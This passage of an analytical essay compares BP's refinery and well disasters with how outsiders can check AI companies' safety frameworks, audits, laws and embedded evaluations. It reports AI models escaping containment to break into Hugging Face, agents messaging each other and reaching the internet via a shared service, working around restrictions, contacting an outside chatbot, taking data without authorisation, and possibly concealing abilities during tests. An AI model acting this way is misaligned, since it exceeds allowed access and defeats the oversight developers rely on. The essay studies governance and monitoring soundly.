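Toledo had also done worst on two of the three survey statements above in 2006. That was a good reason to examine Toledo closely at the time, but it is weak evidence about what caused a fire in 2022. Many of the workers and managers must have changed in the 16 years between. BP had also sold Texas City and Carson by 2022, which left three of the original five refineries. If a fatal fire was equally likely at each, there was a one in three chance that it would happen at Toledo.

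### An illustrative calculation

A calculation shows why these methods deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose 100 companies have safety systems that work and another 100 have systems that exist only on paper. An outsider who knows nothing else about a company should give it a 50% chance of having a working system.

Suppose 95 of the companies with working systems publish a polished safety document, and so do 90 of those with systems that exist only on paper. Of the 185 companies with such a document, 95 (51%) have a working system, so reading the document barely changes the odds that a company's system works.

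A surprise inspection of the actual work is more informative if companies with working systems get different results from those without. If 80 of the companies with working systems pass and only 20 of the others do, a company that passes has an 80% chance of having a working system. The table gives other cases. All the numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Evidence | Seen at companies with working systems | Seen at companies with paper systems | Chance that the system works |
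|---|---|---|---|
| Polished document | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 51% |
| No polished document | 5 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 33% |
| Clean inspection of paperwork only | 80 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 52% |
| Clean inspection of the work, announced in advance | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Clean surprise inspection of the work | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80% |
| Surprise inspection of the work that finds serious faults | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 20% |

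With these numbers, a missing document is more informative than a polished one, because almost every company can produce a polished one. Inspecting the paperwork is also nearly useless, even on site, since a company whose safety system exists only on paper is likely to have good paperwork.

A second clean surprise inspection would raise the chance from 80% to 94%, but only if the two results were independent. Inspectors who look at the same equipment both times will tend to miss the same faults, so it would be better to check something different on the second visit.

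## What outsiders can check about AI companies' safety frameworks

Anyone can read the leading AI companies' safety frameworks, but inspections inside the companies, like those that exposed the faults at Texas City, are only beginning. As of December 2026, outsiders can check whether a company has published what it promised to publish, but it is much harder for them to check whether its staff follow the rest of the framework.

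### What the frameworks contain

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published its first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 only 12 had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

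METR compared the 12 documents and found nine common elements. Most companies set capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Most also promise to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without the company's safeguards.

| Element | Companies that include it, out of 12 |
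|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of released models | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| When and how often to test models | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

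The thresholds depend on the last element, which is easy to overlook. If a company tests a dangerous model badly, the model will seem to fall below the threshold, and the framework won't require the company to strengthen its safeguards.

### Who decides that a model is dangerous

The three leading companies' thresholds for biological weapons are similar. Google DeepMind's comes from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which METR quotes.

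| Company | The threshold, in outline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to raise the expected harm, at a severe scale, above what it would be without generative AI |

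Two honest teams could test the same model and disagree about whether its help was "significant" or "meaningful". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes tests with pass marks set in advance, but bases the final decision on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This is sensible, since a single test can mislead. OpenAI also says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. But relying on judgement means that an outsider cannot prove the company wrong by pointing to a test score.

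In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic tries to set a more exact threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Suppose that computing power and better methods together normally make AI training nine times more effective in a year. Doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. Most of the data needed for this calculation are inside the company, and so is the evidence about what caused the speed-up.

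OpenAI has applied a threshold in its safety framework even when that meant pausing work on a model. Its *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on Astra because the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, and the rating required stronger safeguards. The pause is better evidence that the framework influences decisions than anything in its text.

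However, OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said the text, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" to codify its newer practices. So for several months, the published framework was one that OpenAI itself considered out of date.

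### Firm promises and conditional ones

A framework can contain firm commitments, goals and recommendations for others, which are easy to confuse. Anthropic labels them clearly. It lists its own plans in one column and, in another, what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in 2023 the company had promised to pause if its safeguards fell short. A separate roadmap contains its goals for improving security and other safeguards, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

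OpenAI makes a firmer promise not to release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. But the company can adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. It may do this only if the overall level of risk does not rise, which outsiders would find very hard to check.

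The table shows some of the two companies' promises and who could tell if they were broken.

| Promise | Sign of a breach | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months | Six months pass without a report | Anyone |
| Anthropic will publish each change to its policy by the day it takes effect | A new version appears late | Anyone |
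| OpenAI will publish its safety findings with each new frontier model | A frontier model comes out without them | Anyone, if they agree on what "frontier" means |
| Anthropic will share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees | Fewer employees receive them | Staff |
| Anthropic will keep to the safeguards in its risk reports, or report noteworthy changes | Practice changes and no report mentions it | Staff, and outsiders with access |
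| OpenAI will not release a High-level model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk | The safeguards are too weak | Outside testers in part, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient |

The promises that anyone can check are about publishing documents. They are worth checking because a company that misses a simple deadline gives readers a reason to doubt its harder promises. But a company could publish every document on time while its safeguards were failing.

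About once a year, Anthropic will hire a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company wrote a risk report on time without judging whether the report's conclusions were right.

External reviews of the risk reports themselves would go further. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, will see nearly everything the company has redacted from the public version, and will be free to publish criticism. But Anthropic must hold a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and is redacted so heavily that the public cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps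 choose its directors, can also ask for a review at any time.

Frequent revisions make it harder to check whether a company follows its framework. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so anyone who wants to know whether it kept a promise in May must first find the version that applied then. This would be nearly impossible without the company's public log of changes.

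### What the law requires

California, the European Union and New York have each turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into law.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The state's attorney general |
| EU AI Act, which the code of practice helps companies to follow | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
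| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | The state's attorney general |

SB 53 applies most strictly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, as quoted by METR. The duty to comply matters most, because a company that ignores its framework breaks the law.

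The law also bans developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for companies of this size, but a public finding that a company had lied about safety would probably hurt it more.

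These duties don't necessarily cover everything a company has promised. OpenAI (2026) published its framework for SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May and keeps its *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate documents. A company could therefore break a promise in its better-known policy without breaching the duty to comply, though the ban on false statements about managing risk could still apply to what it said.

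SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, but the public will see only anonymised summaries. The law does not require an outside audit. It protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general may depend heavily on them because no inspector visits to check whether developers follow their frameworks.

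In Europe, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they are meeting their legal duties on the most capable models. Companies that do not sign it, such as Meta, must show this another way. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum fines are much larger than California's.

Signatories give their full framework to the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its summary, and readers can compare it with the code. The code requires signatories to define "measurable" risk levels for every serious risk they identify. OpenAI lists three levels each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. For harmful manipulation, the fourth risk it identifies, it gives no levels and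 calls its approach "exploratory". The full framework may contain them, and OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with manipulation better than testing beforehand, but a regulator could ask specifically about the missing levels.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to resemble California's SB 53 more closely. It will give large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It will also create an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. The act has not yet taken effect, so it cannot yet be evidence of what any company is doing.

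### The promise to hire auditors

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House, and in December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls on its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have basic standards for those controls. It will also try to have independent directors meet by then to check whether it is keeping to the accord.

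The dates make the promises easier to check, and by January it should be clear whether each company has named an auditor. But as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five promises requires a company to publish the auditors' findings, and a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract before anyone had examined a model.

The auditors' task is also broad. They are to "monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That could mean repeating a company's tests, checking its records or watching how staff use its models. Repeating tests or watching staff would reveal much more about practice than checking records. The controls' aims are more specific and include ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected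 ways". An auditor could test this directly by trying to make a model access systems in such ways.

### Grading the documents

Some researchers grade the written frameworks. METR's comparison of 12 companies' frameworks records which elements each one includes, but does not rate how demanding those elements are. A 2025 study by Lily Stelling and colleagues rated the same companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%.

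That result suggests that the whole AI industry falls short of the standards in those other industries, including on points that no AI company had yet addressed. It does not show whether the company that scored 35% follows its framework more closely than the company that scored 8%. A company can also raise its score in a study like this by writing more. If two companies protect their model weights equally well, the one that describes its protection in more detail will score higher.

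The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades AI companies on both their documents and their conduct in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators, and the best overall grade was a C+. The index is useful for a quick comparison, but a single grade that combines policies, published test results and governance cannot show where a company's practice differs from its framework.

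### Checking what companies did

There is less research on conduct. In July 2023 the White House announced the *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, eight promises on safety, security and trust made by seven companies. Nine more joined later. In a 2025 study, Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed scoring guide to rate all 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

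The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Even this study could measure only what companies had disclosed about their conduct, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. A zero therefore means that the public had no evidence that the company had kept its promise. The company may still have protected its models.

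Publication dates are easier to check. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report on the model about three weeks later. Critics said this broke the company's commitments, and Google replied that it had not yet made the model generally available. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI published the day after that release, commits the company to publishing its findings with each frontier model. The facts were public in both cases, and the dispute was over what counts as a release or a frontier model. A company that defines these terms itself can usually say that it has kept its promise.

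A more serious dispute followed in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had breached its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyber capability. The group argued that the framework required models with this rating to have safeguards against acting contrary to their developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and it did not think this model could. The company said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

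OpenAI may have intended this reading from the start, but it gave the explanation after the release. A framework is a weak restraint if the company that wrote it can settle ambiguities after a release. The case also shows why specific wording is valuable. The Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI had linked a named rating to a particular safeguard and had published the rating.

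### Access from the inside

Outside organisations have tested AI models for years, usually just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, points out that a model can do damage inside a company long before its release. The Hugging Face breach arose during development, so a test of the finished model could not have prevented it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as how staff respond to a warning, which a test of the model alone cannot reveal. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in its conclusion because it sells evaluation and monitoring services.

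*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reported that outside testers with access to OpenAI's monitoring had found gaps in its coverage. OpenAI has since extended that coverage. In November OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards since the Hugging Face breach and now monitored most uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

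In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies promised to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts. OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations have quite different tasks:

- Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether its models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
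- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is planned.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
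- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing. The public is more likely to learn something about OpenAI's practice from the other three. Apollo has the most specific task, which is to assess four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. An assessor with the company's records could find such a claim to be false, which is rarely possible with a general statement about commitment to safety.

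The terms limit what the assessors can publish, according to Apollo's account, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Conversations can reveal which rules staff ignore, so this restriction could hide some of the most useful findings.

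Apollo Research has the right to explain how each redaction or refusal affects its conclusions, and its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot. Readers will therefore know roughly where evidence is missing. Those passages are worth reading closely, because it is informative to learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

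Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors. But he argues that the programme falls short of the pledge that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give evaluators employee-level access, and he reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord, which is plausible because the accord asked for less than Altman pledged. On the published terms, OpenAI has not yet met Altman's pledge, since the assessors get only selected materials for agreed purposes, though a first trial may justify some of these limits.

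The visits are also short. A team that stays for six weeks can examine the tests OpenAI is using at the time, but it cannot see whether staff still follow the same procedures under pressure to release the next model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear rules on whom an evaluator should alert about an urgent danger. None of the four can make unannounced inspections of whatever they choose, because they agreed the scope with OpenAI beforehand. Their reports will still be the best public evidence so far of how closely an AI company's practice matches its documents.

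## Applying the BP lessons to AI frameworks, and where the comparison fails

Investigators learned most about BP by tracing individual rules from head office to the people who were supposed to carry them out. Readers can start to trace an AI company's rule in the same way, but they soon reach questions that only someone with access could answer. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before its release.

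### OpenAI's review before staff use

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI keeps a model in an environment without internet access during research. The company does not think it can yet rely on alignment, meaning a model's tendency to behave as its developer intends, to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, it leaves that environment and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, so the review has to assess both the model and the safeguards around it.

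The review applies when a model leaves the isolated environment, which may be well after staff start using it. Researchers sometimes use models inside that environment on a very large scale, and OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working on one mathematical problem. The model behind most of the Hugging Face breach in July was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and it got out during an internal test. A review before staff use would not have stopped it. OpenAI reasonably relies on containment and monitoring before a model leaves the environment, but treating the review as protection against another such breach would repeat the mistake of assuming that OMS governed hired rigs.

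Before a model leaves isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Some tests look for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and others replay records of past coding work to see how the new model would behave. These tests are much closer to the feared harm than BP's injury rate was to a blowout, but they can still miss it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and that, once staff began using it on a limited scale, worked around restrictions in ways the existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access.

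By its own account, OpenAI handled this episode better than BP handled the March kick at Macondo, when BP sent out advice that people soon stopped following. But the OpenAI episode also means that passing the review is weaker evidence about a new kind of model than about a familiar one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that each of the company's methods has limitations.

Cost pressure helps to explain which rules BP's managers dropped, so the resources a safeguard uses also matter. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, which makes it an obvious candidate for cuts when computing power is short.

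OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, may examine the decisions at each stage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations. BP's process safety staff similarly advised managers who could overrule them. A safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation has more power, because it can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. This is good evidence that the committee uses its power over releases, but it provides little evidence about the earlier move from research to staff use.

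OpenAI also says it investigates any failure of its safeguards, whether or not harm followed, and discloses it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure. OpenAI has already disclosed that a model in training took data from a government statistics site without authorisation. A waived requirement would be harder to notice than a failed safeguard. For example, 日本時事新聞 reports that staff using OpenAI's coding tool must generally have an automatic reviewer check potentially dangerous actions. At Texas City, people could mark a step "not applicable" without review, so an assessor should ask who is exempt from OpenAI's rule and who approved the exemption.

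| Question | What OpenAI has made public | What only access could show |
|---|---|---|
| Which models and teams? | Frontier models leaving the isolated environment | Whether any model reached staff without a review |
| What does OpenAI measure? | Alignment, ease of monitoring, specific failures | Whether the tests suit the new model, and what they missed |
| Who checks? | An internal group and a board committee | How often they said no, and what happened then |
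| Are exceptions recorded? | A policy on disclosing incidents | Waived tests, exempt staff and incidents that nobody proposed for disclosure |

The four outside organisations now working with OpenAI could answer some of this, but their published tasks do not include checking the review itself. Transluce comes closest, because it will examine OpenAI's tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to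 speak to other employees.

The lack of access to Slack is a serious limitation. Some of the most revealing evidence about Macondo came from emails. Three days before the blowout, for example, the wells team leader complained in an email about constant changes, which no policy or test result would have shown.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause developing and releasing more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before those models reached the next level of danger. It dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

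Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Shapero (2026) quotes this passage in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* and reports that the AI industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold without assured safety meant stopping. The new one allows more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

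In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke a promise, and that some now consider all AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Many expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

In an earlier retreat, Anthropic removed its original policy's promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, but kept the promise to pause. Collman, Rogero and Brewer noted this in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds AI far more capable than people.

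Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, because a pause by one company might achieve little if others soon overtook it. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause was of little use unless the company would keep it even when pausing hurt its business. The revision is therefore a good reason to put less trust in Anthropic's other promises that would be bad for business to keep. It does not show that AI companies will break every such promise, since OpenAI paused work on Astra when the model approached a threshold in its framework.

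### A loosened rule and an ignored one

Anthropic arguably did better than BP by changing its rule in public, since BP kept strict rules and ignored them. BP's record helps to show how much that difference matters.

Texas City's start-up procedure set a liquid level of 50%, and operators routinely went above it. If managers had openly raised the limit through a management of change review, the reviewers would have had to ask how high the liquid could safely go, and would probably have discovered that the level transmitter could not measure anything above nine feet. Revising a rule openly gives somebody a reason to look at the hazard again and others a chance to object.

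At Macondo, however, the team that wrote the risk register followed a weak rule, and following it did not make the well safer. The rule called for further reductions in risk only where they were "cost beneficial", and the team accepted the risk of losing control of the well.

If a company openly loosens a rule and then follows it, outsiders can see roughly what risk the company is taking. A strict rule that nobody obeys is worse because it misleads outsiders and the company's own directors. But following the looser rule is evidence that the company's documents are accurate, not that its operations are safe, since a rule that demands little is easy to follow. Outsiders also cannot yet confirm that Anthropic follows even the looser version.

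Anthropic publishes redlines, which mark every change to the text, for versions 3.1 to 3.3 of its safety policy. It lists none for 3.0, perhaps because so much of that version was new, so the largest change is the hardest to trace. Redlines can also hide a gradual shift, because they compare each version only with the one before. At Macondo, most of the late changes to the plan were defensible on their own but dangerous in combination. It would be sensible to compare the current policy with the 2023 version as well as the previous one.

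A redline does not record who objected to a change. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies formally document safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to ship. BP's wells team leader got a written answer to his complaint, but it came from his own supervisor, who told him to stay positive.

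### Less is known about the hazards

BP had a great advantage over AI companies because its hazards were well understood. Engineers knew what happens when flammable liquid overflows, that starting up a unit was dangerous and that a flare was safer than an open stack. BP failed mostly because it didn't apply this knowledge.

AI companies know much less about what could go wrong. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) finds that their frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards, and it proposes borrowing one from safety engineering. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), frontier AI also does not yet have the regulations and standards that help companies in other industries work out their detailed safety requirements. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says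 they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

Collman and colleagues compared five AI companies' frameworks, as they stood in early 2025, with practice in older industries. They argue that mature industries assume they have missed something important and prepare for it, while AI companies guard against the dangers they can list in advance. None of the five frameworks stated how much risk the company would accept or provided for estimating its total risk. Tests also show only the minimum a model can do, since someone may later find a way to get more out of it. Unlike a distillation tower, a model might also conceal its abilities during a test.

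One of their comparisons is with the petroleum industry, which often separates "unknown" risks from "known" ones. A known risk is one that the company has formally documented, with either a plan for reducing it or a manager's explicit acceptance. Macondo is an awkward example for them because loss of control of the well was a known risk in this sense. BP had documented it and estimated its cost at no more than $3 million, but that did not make anyone take it seriously.

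Their case for numbers still partly holds despite this objection, because they want companies to publish the estimates so that others can dispute them. BP's figure was internal. If BP had published it, anyone who knew the legal penalty per barrel could have pointed out that even a modest spill would cost more.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view of how new AI is. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, they argue that AI systems are "not so novel" and that the preconditions of earlier disasters, such as constant rush, weak internal controls and a dislike of bad news, are already widespread in the technology industry. They think safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and machines, so testing a model by itself cannot establish it. They also reject the idea of a disaster caused by AI itself, and think talk of one distracts from how real systems fail.

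BP's record supports their view of organisations, because BP understood its hazards well and still had two catastrophes. Their dismissal of risk from AI itself is harder to accept after July, when a model broke into another company's systems during a test. They could fairly reply that the model got out through an ordinary software service that OpenAI had meant to be secure.

Following the rules should therefore count for less at an AI company than at a refinery. If Texas City had carried out its pre-startup review properly, most or all of the people who died would have been elsewhere. An AI company could carry out every review in its framework and still have a kind of accident that nobody had thought to test for.

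### Records and central control

In other respects, an AI company should find it easier than BP did to make its practice match its documents. At BP, a business unit, a contract or a bridging document could keep a rule set in London from reaching a driller.

An AI company can instead build some of its rules into its computers. OpenAI has a central system, the Control Room, that can halt a research job within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop. This works without anyone on the research team having to read a policy.

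A drawback of central control is that one flaw can affect everything connected to it. In the July breach, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used a shared service to exchange messages and reach the internet. BP's loose control at least allowed the Cherry Point refinery to have better safety practices than the Toledo refinery.

AI work also leaves detailed digital records, as BP's operations did. At Texas City, nobody acted on records of five years of irregular start-ups of the tower, and BP sent live data from its rigs to rooms in Houston where nobody watched for kicks. OpenAI's monitors are an improvement because they are automatic and alert people. On 20 September, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took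 two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

The 35-second figure covers only the time after someone gives the order, not the time people need to recognise a problem and decide to act. The crew on the Deepwater Horizon also had equipment that could close the well quickly, but they spent about ten minutes discussing odd pressures before the explosion. A more useful figure would be the time from the start of the behaviour to the halt.

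### Regulators and the pace of change

Regulators could fine BP, but even a record fine did not make it keep all its promises to OSHA. The inspectors' power to spend six months in the refinery was at least as important as the power to fine, because the inspection was how OSHA learned that BP had broken some of those promises.

AI companies in California and the European Union can now be fined too, but California's law does not provide for inspections. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models but does not regulate their developers. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that dangers now appear earlier, during development. The institute offers to help write standards but is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

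The law is stronger for AI in at least one respect. In 2010 no American rule required BP to have a documented safety system for its wells, let alone follow it. California now requires the largest AI developers to comply with their own published frameworks, so violating a framework has legal consequences in itself, which BP's neglect of OMS at Macondo did not.

AI frameworks also change much faster than BP's rules did. Four versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. An inspection as long as OSHA's could have spanned all four, and its findings might have described practices the company had already replaced. But a company that rewrites its rules every few months is less likely to rely on outdated documents, as BP and Transocean did with a hazard assessment from 2004 and a contract that named a superseded safety system.

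### Drift and safety culture

Some researchers think that AI companies will depart from safe practice even if they follow their own procedures. Barkett and colleagues base this on the normalisation of deviance, a concept from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle. People break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions the practice seems normal. They identify four causes:

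- pressure to produce;
- treating past success as proof of safety;
- divisions within an organisation that keep warnings from reaching the people who could act;
- regulators who become too close to the companies they oversee.

They find all four in AI development. For example, companies take a release without incident as evidence that the model is safe and that the tests it passed are adequate, so each such release makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one.

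Texas City fits this account closely, although Barkett and colleagues use *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX as their cases. Eighteen earlier start-ups had ended without an explosion, even though almost all of them had broken the written limits. BP gives less support to their more pessimistic claim that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. BP left many of its processes incomplete, so it had not tried the simpler remedy of carrying them out. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

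The usual answer to drift is a better safety culture. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition, which requires that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance", and suggests that auditors could assess safety culture at AI companies. The companies' documents contain little about it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives eight of 12 companies a score of 10% or lower for risk culture.

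However, a score for the text, whether high or low, is weak evidence about the culture. BP's chief executive called safety the company's "number one priority" two years before Macondo. The Baker Panel learned more from a two-week anonymous survey of workers. An AI company could let an independent group ask its staff whether they feel free to report a safety concern and whether release dates override safety reviews. It could publish the results by team, leaving out the smallest teams, without revealing anything about its models.

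### Why publish rules that practice has not caught up with?

If a company does not yet follow its safety rules, publishing them may reassure people who ought to be worried. Kroll and colleagues similarly criticize AI audits and documentation that focus on models as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". Collman and colleagues object that the frameworks convey more confidence than the companies' knowledge justifies.

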